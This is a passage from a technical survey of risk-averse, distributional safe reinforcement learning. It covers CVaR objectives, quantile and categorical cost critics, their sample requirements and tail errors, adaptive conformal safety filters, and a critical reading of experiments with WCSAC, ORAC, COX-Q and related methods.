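The first is indifference to mixtures. If one set of outcomes is at least as good as another in every possible situation, it must remain so when chance decides which situation occurs. CVaR fails this test in the two-job example. At level 0.75, gambling is better than playing safe on the first job, and the second job is the same either way, yet playing safe is better overall. Expected values always pass, including the expected excess over a fixed threshold, because averaging with the same probabilities preserves the order.

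The second is indifference to scaling, meaning that multiplying all outcomes by γ must not change which is preferred. The function max(x, 0) meets this condition because it shrinks by the same factor, but the average of exp(0.1x) does not. It ranks a certain cost of 10 ahead of an even chance of 0 or 16, but after all costs are halved, it ranks the even chance of 0 or 8 ahead of a certain 5.

Pires and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for optimising an objective step by step in finite runs, and mild sufficient conditions for infinite discounted runs. The theory covers expected utilities, CVaR, keeping several quantities near a target, and trading constraint violations against expected reward. They also show that some objectives require the distributional method even with a stock in the state. CVaR does not require it, because W(s, k) is a single number for each state and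 threshold.

They built a neural-network version and tested it in small grid worlds and on the video game Pong, where a single trained agent could reach different target scores depending on its initial stock. This suggests that networks can learn to use the stock, although reaching a target score in Pong is much easier than controlling a rare accident.

### Other ways of discounting

Moghimi and colleagues extend the theory to discounts other than γᵗ. Under hyperbolic discounting, for example, a cost t steps ahead has weight 1/(1 + t). This weight halves between t = 0 and t = 1 but falls by only about a tenth between t = 9 and t = 10. The agent's policy must therefore depend on the time as well as on its state and stock, and the best action for the same state and stock can change during a run.

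Working backwards from the end provably finds the best policy if the horizon is finite and known and the objective is indifferent to mixtures. Indifference to scaling is no longer necessary, because the agent knows the time and can convert every outcome back to its value at the start. This allows objectives such as the exponential average. CVaR can also be optimised this way, with a final search over the initial stock.

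In a small grid world, Moghimi and colleagues had an agent choose among six targets at different distances, most of which had uncertain rewards. They combined three degrees of risk aversion with two discounts, γᵗ with γ = 0.8 and the hyperbolic one, and each of the six combinations led to a different target. Switching to the hyperbolic discount moved the risk-neutral agent to a nearer target but each risk-averse agent to a farther one. A designer who changes the discount to make training more stable may therefore also change which risks the agent takes.

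Runs without an end are harder because, under hyperbolic discounting, the discount factor from one step to the next approaches 1, so the usual contraction argument fails. Moghimi and colleagues propose following the intended preferences up to a chosen time and then switching to a risk-neutral policy with an ordinary discount, and they bound the resulting loss. The switch is reasonable because distant costs have little weight, and a smooth utility function is almost a straight line over small differences. Their result covers smooth utilities, but the function max(x, 0) that represents CVaR has a corner at zero. If a run's accumulated cost is close to the threshold, even small later costs can fall on either side of that corner, and the now risk-neutral agent will treat both sides alike.

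## Can the tail be learned from data?

An agent that limits its CVaR needs accurate cost distributions, which it usually has to learn from experience. Its estimate of the tail can be wrong because it has seen too few accidents, or because the format in which it stores the distribution can't represent their costs.

### Bins and quantiles

A categorical critic fixes a grid of possible costs, or bins, and learns the probability of each. After a Bellman update the costs no longer lie on the grid, so the critic splits each cost's probability between the two neighbouring bins, giving more to the closer one. With bins at 0, 10, 20 and so on, a cost of 13 becomes 10 with probability 0.7 and 20 with probability 0.3.

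A quantile critic fixes the probabilities and learns the costs. It stores N costs q₁ to q_N, each with probability 1/N, and the i-th should match the quantile at level τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2N). Four quantiles therefore have the levels 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The critic learns them by quantile regression. For a guess q and an observed cost z, the loss is

L(q, z) = τ (z − q) if z ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − z) if z < q

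At τ = 0.9, guessing too low by 1 gives a loss of 0.9 and guessing too high by 1 gives a loss of 0.1. The average loss is lowest when 90% of costs lie below the guess.

The agent doesn't have to wait for a run to end before it learns. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, study an update that replaces the observed total with targets built from the next state's quantiles:

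qᵢ(s) ← qᵢ(s) + η ( τᵢ − share of the targets c + γ qⱼ(s′) that lie below qᵢ(s) )

where η is the step size. Suppose the four quantiles at s are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and those at s′ are 0, 0, 2 and 10. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the targets are 1, 1, 2.8 and 10. Three of the four lie below the top quantile, so with η = 0.1 it moves by 0.1 × (0.875 − 0.75), from 8 to 8.0125. The second quantile has two targets below it and falls from 2 to 1.9875.

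Each quantile's update depends on how many targets fall below it, not on how far away they are. If the highest target were 1,000 instead of 10, the top quantile would still rise by 0.0125. This makes learning stable even when costs have infinite variance, but also means that one catastrophic trip moves the estimate no further than a mildly bad one.

### What the projection does to the answer

With either format, the convergence argument must also cover the projection after each Bellman update. The table lists the known results for a fixed policy and costs between 0 and 1 per step.

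| Format | Distance that contracts | Factor | Largest distance from fixed point to truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| N bins | Cramér | √γ | 1/((1 − γ)√(N − 1)), in Cramér distance |
| N quantiles | ∞-Wasserstein | γ | 1/(2N(1 − γ)²), in ordinary Wasserstein distance |

The Cramér distance is the square root of the integrated squared difference between two cumulative distribution functions. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is the largest gap between matching quantiles. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) proved the contraction for quantiles and noted that it does not carry over directly to Wasserstein distances that average over quantiles.

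Both error bounds go to zero as N grows, but slowly. With γ = 0.99, the bound for 51 bins is 14, although two distributions on this range can't be more than 10 apart. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 100 takes 5,000 quantiles. These are worst-case bounds. Rowland and colleagues show that if everything becomes deterministic after k steps, the quantile bound is multiplied by 1 − γᵏ, which makes it about ten times smaller for k = 10. Bins don't benefit in the same way, because they keep spreading probability even when nothing is random.

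That spreading is at least conservative, because replacing 13 with a gamble between 10 and 20 that has the same mean can only raise the CVaR, and later Bellman updates don't reverse this. With an exact model and a grid that covers every possible cost, a categorical critic therefore never understates the CVaR of accumulated cost. But it may overstate the CVaR considerably. For example, it assigns a CVaR of 20 at level 0.05 to a cost that is certain to be 13.

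Quantiles have no such guarantee, and even their mean can be wrong. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) bounds the error in the mean by the same 1/(2N(1 − γ)²).

### How many samples a distribution takes

Learning a whole distribution sounds much harder than learning its mean. By one standard measure it isn't. Rowland, Wenliang and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, assume a simulator that can produce n next states from every state. They estimate the transition probabilities from these samples and solve a linear system for the categorical fixed point. To bring the Wasserstein error below ε at every state with high probability, it is enough that

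n ≈ 1/(ε² (1 − γ)³)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. No method can do better in general, and the rate for the mean is the same. The number of bins has to be large enough but does not otherwise enter the rate, so extra bins cost computation and no extra data.

*Statistical Efficiency of Distributional Temporal Difference Learning and Freedman's Inequality* (2024) extends the rate to incremental learning, including versions that learn from one continuous stream of experience. With a single stream, the bound on the number of steps also grows in proportion to 1/μ, where μ is the share of time the agent spends in its least visited state. This factor matters a lot for safety because a competent agent is rarely close to an accident. If it is that close on one step in 10,000, the bound is 10,000 times larger.

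A Wasserstein error of ε can still mean an error of ε/α in CVaR, so a CVaR guarantee derived from the Wasserstein error needs 1/α² times as many samples, or 400 times as many at α = 0.05. The factor is exactly 400 on the delivery robot's route A, where it takes about 4,900 trips to estimate the average cost with a standard error of 0.1 and about 1.96 million to estimate CVaR with the same standard error. For the same number of trips, the two estimates have the same percentage error, because CVaR on this route is 20 times the mean.

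The comparable theory for quantiles dates from 2026. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Peng and Zhang, 2026) proves that with n samples per state and action, the error in the worst-estimated quantile is at most of order √(N/n). *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the incremental update achieves the same rate after n steps if its step size shrinks suitably. With a constant step size η, the error bound levels off at about √η.

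Under these bounds, quadrupling the number of quantiles N to see further into the tail requires four times as much data for the same accuracy. In *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) show when this extra data is needed. If every per-step cost between 0 and 1 has a probability density above some positive minimum, it isn't needed, and the error is of order 1/√n for any N. If the density falls to zero at the ends of the range, the extra data isn't needed for distances that average over quantiles, up to the 2-Wasserstein distance. It is still needed for distances that put more weight on the worst quantile, because a tiny error in probability moves a quantile a long way where outcomes are sparse. Cheng and Zhang construct an example in which no estimator avoids this requirement.

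These theorems require costs that vary continuously, which excludes the most common safety cost, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. They also measure the distance to the quantile fixed point, not to the true distribution. Cheng, Peng and Zhang bound the gap between the two by 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the true quantile function over a probability step of 1/(2N). On route A the quantile function jumps from 0 to 50, so the bound stays above 50 no matter how many quantiles the critic uses.

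### Where rare harm disappears

With 32 quantiles, the highest level is 63/64, or about 0.984, and each quantile stands for 3.1% of the probability. CVaR at level 0.01 therefore depends only on the learned value of the highest quantile, and the critic cannot represent a difference between the worst 1% of outcomes and the next 2%.

On route A, where an accident has probability 0.02 and costs 50, the top quantile is 50 and the other 31 are 0. The critic's mean is then 1.56 instead of the true 1, and its CVaR at level 0.05 is 31 instead of 20. If the accident rate falls to 0.015, the top quantile also drops to 0, so the critic's CVaR is 0 when the true value is 15.

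In a longer task, every update can erase the harm again. Suppose that at each step an accident happens with probability 0.01, incurs a cost of 1 and ends the run. Otherwise, the agent stays where it is. Every run eventually ends in an accident, and with γ = 0.99 the true expected cost is 0.50. If all 32 quantiles start at 0, then 99% of the targets are 0, which is more than the 98.4% needed to keep the top quantile at 0. Zero is therefore a fixed point, and it is the only one because the update is a contraction. More data won't help, since Rowland, Munos and colleagues prove that the incremental update converges to the fixed point with probability 1. With 100 quantiles, the critic would predict an accident on only half of all runs. A categorical critic whose grid covers all possible costs would get the mean of 0.50 right, because splitting costs between bins preserves the mean.

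Harm that the quantiles can represent may still take a long time to appear in the estimates. On route A with η = 0.1, the top quantile rises by 0.098 after an accident and falls by 0.0016 after a clean trip. On average it gains 0.0004 per trip, so rising from 0 to 50 takes about 114,000 trips. A larger step size speeds this up but makes the estimate noisier.

No format for representing the distribution can make up for accidents missing from the data. If an event has probability 0.01 per run, it takes 299 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Estimating its rate with a standard error of 20% of that rate takes about 2,500 runs. For an event with probability 0.0001, the corresponding numbers are about 30,000 and 250,000.

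A simulator that can start runs from any state reduces these numbers when harm requires several events in a row. Suppose an accident requires a skid and then a failed recovery, each with probability 0.1. Among 600 ordinary runs, about six will end in an accident. If the designer instead starts 300 runs before the skid and 300 just after it, about 30 of the first set will skid and about 30 of the second will fail to recover. Multiplying the two rates gives a better estimate of the accident probability. The theorems that assume a simulator rely on being able to choose where runs start, which a robot learning on real roads can't do.

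### How tail errors travel backwards

Because the targets contain the critic's own estimates, an error at one state spreads to the states before it. The error in the mean shrinks more the less often the agent reaches that state, but the error in the tail may not shrink at all. Suppose 10% of runs reach an icy ramp and then cost 50, while all other runs cost nothing. If the critic wrongly puts the cost after the ramp at 10, its estimate of the mean cost at the start is too low by 4, but its estimate of the CVaR at level 0.05 is too low by 40.

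A quantile's target can also come from the quantile itself. Rowland, Munos and colleagues give an example that works equally well with costs, in which an agent moves at random between a state that costs 2 and a state that costs −1, with γ = 0.9. If the critic has two quantiles, the upper one at the costly state converges to 20, the cost of staying there forever. The critic then gives probability 0.5 to an outcome that has probability 0, and the other quantiles rise too because their targets depend on this one. With 100 quantiles, the distribution as a whole is close to the truth, but one quantile is still at 20, so the critic's estimate of CVaR at level 0.01 is exactly 20.

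When the agent also chooses its actions, estimation errors tend to make it underestimate harm. Suppose ten actions have the same true cost and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will be 1.54 too low on average, and it then enters the targets of earlier states. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, name this underestimation as a main reason why agents that learn from stored experience exceed their cost limits.

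### Several critics instead of one

Their method, COX-Q, trains several quantile critics. To counter the underestimation, it pools the quantiles of all the critics and discards the lowest ones before computing targets. If two critics have the cost quantiles 0, 0, 2, 10 and 0, 1, 4, 14, the pooled mean is 3.9, and discarding the two lowest values raises it to 5.2.

COX-Q also measures ignorance by how much its critics disagree. For each quantile level, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ across critics, forms the bound μ − βσ, and averages the bounds over the upper levels to get a CVaR. The minus sign makes this an optimistic estimate of cost, which the agent uses to decide where to explore. A cautious designer would use μ + βσ. If three critics estimate the top quantile as 40, 50 and 60, then with β = 1 the optimistic bound is 42 and the cautious one is 58.

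Neither bound comes with a stated probability of holding. Li, Kooij and Spaan assume accurate cost estimates in their derivation and concede that exploration costs are not effectively controlled when the critics are unreliable, especially early in training. Critics trained on the same data can share an error, just as simulators can. If the data include no accident, every critic can estimate a cost of 0, and no choice of β produces a warning.

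### Recalibrating a filter while it runs

Another remedy is to leave the critic unchanged and measure its error. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) does this for a filter that switches from a task policy to a learned safe policy. Its method, ACoFi, keeps adjusting the conformal threshold during deployment, whereas Seo and colleagues set theirs beforehand.

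Let Q be the critic's predicted worst violation for the chosen action. Once the agent has observed the next state s′, it can update this figure with the discounted safety Bellman equation:

R = (1 − γ) h + γ max{ h, V(s′) }

The prediction was too optimistic by max(R − Q, 0). ACoFi stores these errors and takes their quantile q at level 1 − r, where r is the share of misses that it currently allows. A miss is a step on which the error exceeds q. The task policy may act only if

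Q + q < (1 − γ) h − γ ε

where ε is a safety margin. R is never below (1 − γ)h + γV(s′), so unless the step is a miss, the next state has V(s′) < −ε.

The method adjusts r after each step. With a target miss rate of 0.2 and an adjustment size of 0.05, a miss lowers r by 0.04 and any other step raises it by 0.01. Lowering r makes q larger and the filter more cautious. If r falls too low, q becomes infinite and the safe policy takes over. Four steps without a miss offset the drop from one miss, so the long-run miss rate must approach 0.2. If r starts at 0.2, the miss rate over 1,000 steps is within 0.017 of the target. Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, this guarantee doesn't assume that the future resembles the past.

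However, the guarantee applies to the learned value V, not to actual safety. If the critic is wrong in a consistent way, Q and R match, and the filter detects no error until the violation itself raises h. The guarantee also covers an average over steps, so the miss rate can be far below 0.2 even if there is a crash once in a thousand steps. Huriot and colleagues call it a soft guarantee and don't assume that the safe policy is always safe.

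The filter was tested on a simulated car that gets a top-down view of its surroundings and must avoid two obstacles. The critic had been trained with constant speed and exact steering. The table gives the average number of steps per run, out of about 600, on which the learned value violated the safety margin.

| Test conditions | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
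| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

Part of the improvement may come from greater caution, since ACoFi used the safe policy more often in all four tests, and more than twice as often under training conditions. A harder navigation task provides better evidence for the adaptive threshold. With a target miss rate of 0.2, ACoFi had 36 unsafe steps per thousand, compared with 140 for the fixed threshold, while using the safe policy slightly less. But the car reached only about 1.2 goals per run with either filter, compared with 5.9 without one. The unsafe-step counts also come from the learned value, so they don't measure how often the car hit something.

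## What the experiments show

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, or WCSAC, was the first widely used method to constrain the tail of a learned cost distribution. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, built it on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience and gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions, which helps it explore. SAC-Lagrangian, the usual safe version, adds a multiplier and limits the expected cost. WCSAC instead requires

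CVaR_α(Z) ≤ d

It keeps the multiplier λ but penalises the estimated CVaR instead of the estimated mean.

Yang and colleagues motivate the change with an agent that can move twice, earning a reward of 1 and incurring a cost of 1 each time. If it moves with probability 0.9 at each step, its expected cost is 1.8, which meets a budget of 1.95. Yet on 81% of runs it moves both times and incurs a cost of 2, exceeding the budget by 0.05. The example therefore shows violations that are frequent but small.

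### Two estimates of the tail

The original critic learns a mean μ and a variance σ² for each state and action, and treats the cost as normally distributed. CVaR then has a closed form:

CVaR_α = μ + σ φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

where φ is the standard normal density. The factor multiplying σ is 0.80 at α = 0.5 and 2.06 at α = 0.05.

A Gaussian critic can get the tail wrong even when its mean and variance are exactly right. The delivery robot's route A has a mean cost of 1 and a standard deviation of 7. At α = 0.02, the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of 17.9 when the true value is 50, so the critic underestimates severe risks on this route. It also overestimates milder ones, giving 6.6 instead of 2 at α = 0.5.

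Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) added a quantile version in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*. Its network takes a probability level as input and returns the cost at that level. To estimate CVaR, the method averages the network's outputs at random levels between 1 − α and 1.

One experiment compared the two critics on a toy problem in which a spy chooses how much risk to take on each mission. In one variant, spies who gather too little information retire after five missions, so total costs fall into two clusters. The Gaussian critic met its CVaR limit only for α between 0.7 and 1. The quantile critic met it at every α tested, but became more over-cautious as α fell.

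### A smaller tail and a smaller mean

The 2021 experiments used a simulated robot that drives to a goal past one hazard and incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside it. The cost limit was 15 per run. Yang and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and tested it on 300 runs.

| Method | Mean cost | CVaR at level 0.1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
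| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The most cautious WCSAC agent (α = 0.1) reduced both mean cost and CVaR tenfold relative to SAC-Lagrangian, so harm became rarer or milder, but it was no less concentrated. For both agents, CVaR is ten times the mean, up to rounding, which is the maximum possible, so nearly all of their cost comes from the worst tenth of runs.

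An expected-cost budget of 1.5 would also have guaranteed a CVaR of at most 15, but Yang and colleagues did not run the obvious control, SAC-Lagrangian with that budget. The table shows that WCSAC is safer at the same nominal limit, but without that control, the improvement could be due entirely to greater caution.

The agent with α = 0.9 supports this reading. CVaR at level 0.9 is at most 11% above the mean, so the constraint is hardly stricter than an ordinary budget, yet the agent's mean cost still fell by 71%. This may be partly because the Gaussian formula can overestimate CVaR. If a tenth of runs have a cost of 142 and the rest have zero cost, the formula gives a CVaR of about 22 at this level, but the true value is below 16.

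### Changing the critic and changing the summary

The 2022 experiments allow a better comparison, because Yang and colleagues ran each critic with two constraints, one on the mean and one on CVaR at level 0.5. They used ten seeds and 1,000 test runs. In PointGoal, a simple robot drives to targets among hazards, and in CarButton, a car-like robot must press the right button while avoiding moving obstacles. The limit was 25 in both tasks.

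| Critic and constraint | PointGoal reward | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.5 | CarButton reward | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean | 23.1 | 40.4 | 61.2 | 11.5 | 65.0 | 80.9 |
| Gaussian, CVaR | 19.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 7.1 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| Quantile, mean | 15.5 | 23.4 | 28.7 | 1.4 | 24.0 | 32.3 |
| Quantile, CVaR | 9.2 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 16.0 | 20.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, mean | 17.8 | 24.5 | 30.1 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 35.1 |

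Most of the reduction in mean cost came from the change of critic. With the constraint still on the mean, replacing the Gaussian critic with the quantile critic cut the mean cost from 40.4 to 23.4 in PointGoal and from 65.0 to 24.0 in CarButton. Both critics should converge to the same mean, so this gain comes from how they train, not from constraining the tail. Yang and colleagues found that the Gaussian agents' multipliers soon settled at small values although real costs were far above the limit, apparently because the critics underestimated the cost of unsafe policies.

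PPO-Lagrangian, which learns no cost distribution, came close to the quantile critic's results when both constrained mean cost, so learning a distribution was not essential for this gain.

Changing the quantile agent's constraint from the mean to CVaR isolates the effect of constraining the tail. We can compare the result with a hypothetical agent that meets a tighter budget by reducing every cost by the same proportion. The last column gives the mean cost at which this hypothetical agent would have the same CVaR as the tail-constrained agent.

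| Task | Mean cost, mean constraint | Mean cost, CVaR constraint | Mean cost after proportional shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv (one fixed hazard, limit 8) | 7.8 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| PointGoal | 23.4 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| CarButton | 24.0 | 16.0 | 15.0 |

In PointGoal, the CVaR constraint changed the shape of the distribution, because it shrank the tail while leaving the mean higher than proportional shrinking would have. It also reduced the reward by 40%. The effect on shape was weak in CarButton, and in StaticEnv the mean fell further than proportional shrinking required. The study did not include an agent with a tighter budget, so it doesn't show whether such an agent would have kept more or less of its reward.

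WCSAC also constrains discounted cost, whereas the tests measure total cost over a run. Its critic predicts discounted cost from every state in the stored experience, so the method converts the limit for a whole run into a discounted one. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, a limit of 25 becomes 2.5. The conversion assumes that costs arise evenly over the run, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly correct. If a robot's only costs come from 25 consecutive steps in a hazard, its total is exactly at the limit, but its discounted cost on entering the hazard is about 22, far above 2.5.

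### A maze that needs the tail

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found that WCSAC's caution can stop it from exploring. Their method, ORAC, trains several quantile critics and steers exploration towards actions that might have a high reward and a low CVaR of cost. The policy the agent finally uses is still cautious.

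McCarthy and colleagues tested each method in a maze with two routes to the goal. The short route earns more reward but has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present. The long route always has a cost of 4. The CVaR of the cost at level 0.05 must not exceed 5, so only the long route is acceptable. They trained each method with ten seeds and counted how often it learned to take the long route.

| Probability of a guard | Mean cost of short route | SAC-Lagrangian | WCSAC | ORAC |
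|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4.7 | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 3.8 | 0% | 30% | 80% |

With a guard probability of 0.15, an expected-cost budget of 4.5 would rule out the short route and permit the long one, so a tighter budget could replace the tail constraint. With a probability of 0.10, no budget can do this. The short route has the lower mean cost, so any budget that permits the long route also permits the short one, which the agent would prefer for its higher reward. The agent's success in this case therefore depends on the tail constraint and can't be due to a stricter limit on mean cost.

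When WCSAC failed to find the long route, it could get stuck and take neither route to the goal. ORAC and WCSAC have the same constraint, so ORAC's advantage comes from better exploration.

### Tests on harder tasks

In the other experiments by McCarthy and colleagues, it is harder to separate the effect of constraining the tail from the effect of being more cautious overall. PointGoal1 and PointButton1 are navigation tasks like those above, with a limit of 10 and α = 0.5. In CityLearn, the agent controls a building's temperature for a month with random power cuts. There, α is 0.05 and the limit is 720, which allows an average error of one degree per hour.

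| Task | Method | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR at the chosen level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 |
| | WCSAC | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| | ORAC | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| PointButton1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 |
| | WCSAC | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| | ORAC | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| CityLearn | SAC-Lagrangian | −606 | 773 | 861 |
| | WCSAC | −1,418 | 623 | 700 |
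| | ORAC | −1,299 | 630 | 703 |

SAC-Lagrangian is a weak baseline because its mean cost exceeds its own limit in all three tasks. A better-trained expected-cost agent would already be safer. McCarthy and colleagues also did not try a tighter limit.

The ratio of CVaR to mean cost also provides little evidence that the tail methods made the worst runs less extreme. In PointGoal1 it is 1.6 for SAC-Lagrangian and 1.8 for ORAC, and in CityLearn it is about 1.12 for all three methods. If that ratio held in CityLearn, an expected-cost agent that kept its mean cost at or below 645 would have met the CVaR limit.

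The CityLearn results include one sign that WCSAC and ORAC prepare better for rare events than SAC-Lagrangian. During power cuts, the share of steps with a temperature violation was 0.73 for SAC-Lagrangian, 0.70 for WCSAC and 0.65 for ORAC. But the share of energy demand that went unmet during the cuts was no lower with WCSAC or ORAC than with SAC-Lagrangian.

The WCSAC in this table is a modified version. When McCarthy and colleagues averaged the upper quantiles as Yang and colleagues had, the CVaR was 14.3 in PointGoal1 and 25.8 in PointButton1, both above the limit of 10. They therefore switched to the general formula for CVaR with a trial threshold, which reduced the CVaR to 9.0 and 13.0. They suspect that the original estimate is harder to optimise because it isn't linear in the cost distribution.

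### Better learning or a better summary?

COX-Q, the method with pooled quantile critics, formally constrains the expected cost. It also trains its policy on an upper-tail estimate, but only in the navigation tasks. Li and colleagues report that in tasks where a robot must walk or run without exceeding a speed limit, COX-Q's test costs soon fell to nearly zero, although the budget was 5. In navigation tasks, its reward was similar to or higher than that of earlier methods.

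In an ablation, Li and colleagues kept the pooled critics but removed the optimistic exploration. This version still earned more reward than the baselines, so they credit most of the gain to the critics. The exploration rule mainly kept costs down during training on the speed-limited tasks and made little difference in navigation.

The experiments also included simulated driving, with 2,000 runs per scenario. CAL is an expected-cost method that deliberately leans towards overestimating cost. The ORAC agent used the same pooled critics as COX-Q.

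| Scenario | SAC-Lagrangian collisions | CAL collisions | ORAC collisions | COX-Q collisions | ORAC timeouts | COX-Q timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 194 | 186 | 97 | 99 | 887 | 0 |
| Intersection | 33 | 23 | 18 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| T-junction | 55 | 36 | 28 | 21 | 86 | 5 |

In overtaking, ORAC had about as few collisions as COX-Q, but it was so cautious that it failed to reach its goal in time on 44% of runs. COX-Q avoided collisions without failing this often. Each result comes from a single trained policy, though, so another random seed could change the smaller differences.

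CAL comes closest to the missing control, because it adds caution to an expected cost without learning a distribution. COX-Q beat it in every scenario. But the two methods also differ in their critics and exploration, and Li and colleagues gave all methods the same cost limit of 0.01. A collision costs 10, so, without discounting, that limit allows one collision per thousand runs, and no method achieved a rate that low.

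*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) combines a quantile cost critic with a group of reward critics, and adds random noise to the reward critics' training updates so that they explore different solutions. It also adjusts λ using the CVaR of recent runs instead of the critic's estimate, so that a critic that underestimates cost can't reduce the penalty to zero. On ten simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25 and α = 0.5, it had the lowest or joint-lowest mean cost on seven. The table gives reward and mean cost for four of the ten. TD3-Lagrangian is an expected-cost method built on a different learning algorithm.

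| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | TD3-Lagrangian | WCSAC | Safe Langevin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 1,707 / 13.7 | 1,613 / 23.9 | 2,846 / 10.6 | 3,104 / 3.6 |
| Walker, speed limit | 2,582 / 28.2 | 2,873 / 23.6 | 2,705 / 29.1 | 3,004 / 5.1 |
| PointGoal1 | 15.0 / 20.0 | 22.8 / 29.2 | 5.5 / 3.2 | 11.0 / 16.9 |
| PointCircle1 | 71.6 / 29.0 | 69.6 / 4.0 | 36.4 / 10.7 | 46.7 / 19.2 |

On the two speed-limited tasks, the new method had the highest reward and the lowest cost of these four. Greater caution alone would not normally produce both. The reward critics are a likely reason, since removing the noise from their training in an ablation lowered rewards and made costs more variable. In PointCircle1, however, TD3-Lagrangian was both safer and more rewarding than either tail method. These comparisons also include only mean costs, so they don't show whether the worst runs improved.

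Another ablation varied α from 0.2 to 1, the value at which CVaR equals the mean. Lower values reduced the average cost during training, while reward remained competitive. With α = 1, the cost often hovered around the limit or exceeded it. The ablation changes only how costs are summarized, but it doesn't separate the effect of that choice from the effect of greater caution. For example, if half of the recent runs cost 10 and half cost 30, their mean is 20 and their CVaR at level 0.5 is 30. With a limit of 25, using the mean lowers λ and using the CVaR raises it. An expected-cost agent with a limit of 15 would raise λ by the same amount as the CVaR agent, since both would be 5 over their limits.

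The paper's theoretical argument for CVaR also compares the two constraints at the same limit β. If the learned quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, constraining the estimated CVaR guarantees a true CVaR of at most β + δ/√α, while constraining the mean guarantees only (β + δ)/α. But if a designer set the limit on the mean at αβ, the second bound would be β + δ/α. At α = 0.5, the two guarantees would then be β + 1.4δ and β + 2δ, which are much closer than under the same limit. CVaR's remaining advantage is that the tighter limit on the mean can exclude policies with acceptable tails, as it did with route B.

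### A quantile critic for the worst violation

All of these methods accumulate costs. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues instead applied quantile critics to the worst violation, so that an agent could explore without accidents. They first trained a safety policy in simulation, where runs can start from any state. They then froze it and trained a second policy to reach goals, with the safety policy ready to take over.

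The safety policy has two sets of quantile critics. The reachability critics predict the worst violation, using the recursion that mixes in the present level. The time critics predict how long the policy needs to reach a region safely away from any failure. The policy earns a reward of 1 for each step in that region, so if it arrives after T steps and stays, its discounted total reward is x = γᵀ/(1 − γ). Solving for T gives T = log((1 − γ)x)/log γ, which converts each learned quantile into a number of steps.

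The switching rule reads the worst 10% of each distribution:

1. If the predicted worst violation in that tail is above −0.1, the state counts as maximally risky.
2. Otherwise, the risk is the average predicted time to reach the safe region in the slowest 10% of cases.
3. The safety policy takes over when the risk rises above one threshold, and gives control back when the risk of the goal-seeking action falls below another.

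The safety policy itself learns from the means of both distributions. The tails affect only when to switch.

One test used a cart that must balance a pole while moving to a target, and the other used a simulated Skydio X2 drone. Both systems fail quickly under random actions and have states from which failure is unavoidable. The cart explored for 500,000 steps in each of 12 training runs, and the drone for a million steps in each of nine. With the best versions, no training run had more than 27 accidents with the cart or seven with the drone, and some runs had none.

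The baseline, a goal-reaching agent with no safety constraint, had far more accidents than the safe method. It reached about 98% of goals with the cart, compared with 70% for the safe method. With the drone, the two success rates were almost the same. The comparison shows that the system as a whole prevents accidents, but it doesn't show whether using a distribution helped, because the experiments included no expected-cost agent, with either the same budget or a tighter one.

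The ablation removed the reachability critics from the safety policy's training, from the switching rule, or from both. With the cart, using the critics in both places gave the fewest accidents and the highest share of goals reached, while using them only for switching did poorly on both measures. With the drone, using them only for switching gave the fewest accidents, at most seven compared with ten when they were used in both places, and using them only in training was the least safe. A version whose switching rule considered only the predicted violation, and not time, failed badly in preliminary tests.

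The ablation supports including a prediction of the worst violation, although the best way to use that prediction depended on the robot. It doesn't test whether the tail of the predicted distribution works better than its mean, because every version that used the prediction for switching used the worst 10% of the distribution.

The level of caution alone had a large effect on accidents and goals reached. With both switching thresholds at 30 steps, the cart had no accidents with any seed but reached few goals. Raising both to 70 led to more goals but many accidents. Taking over at 70 and handing back at 30 gave the best compromise between reaching goals and avoiding accidents.

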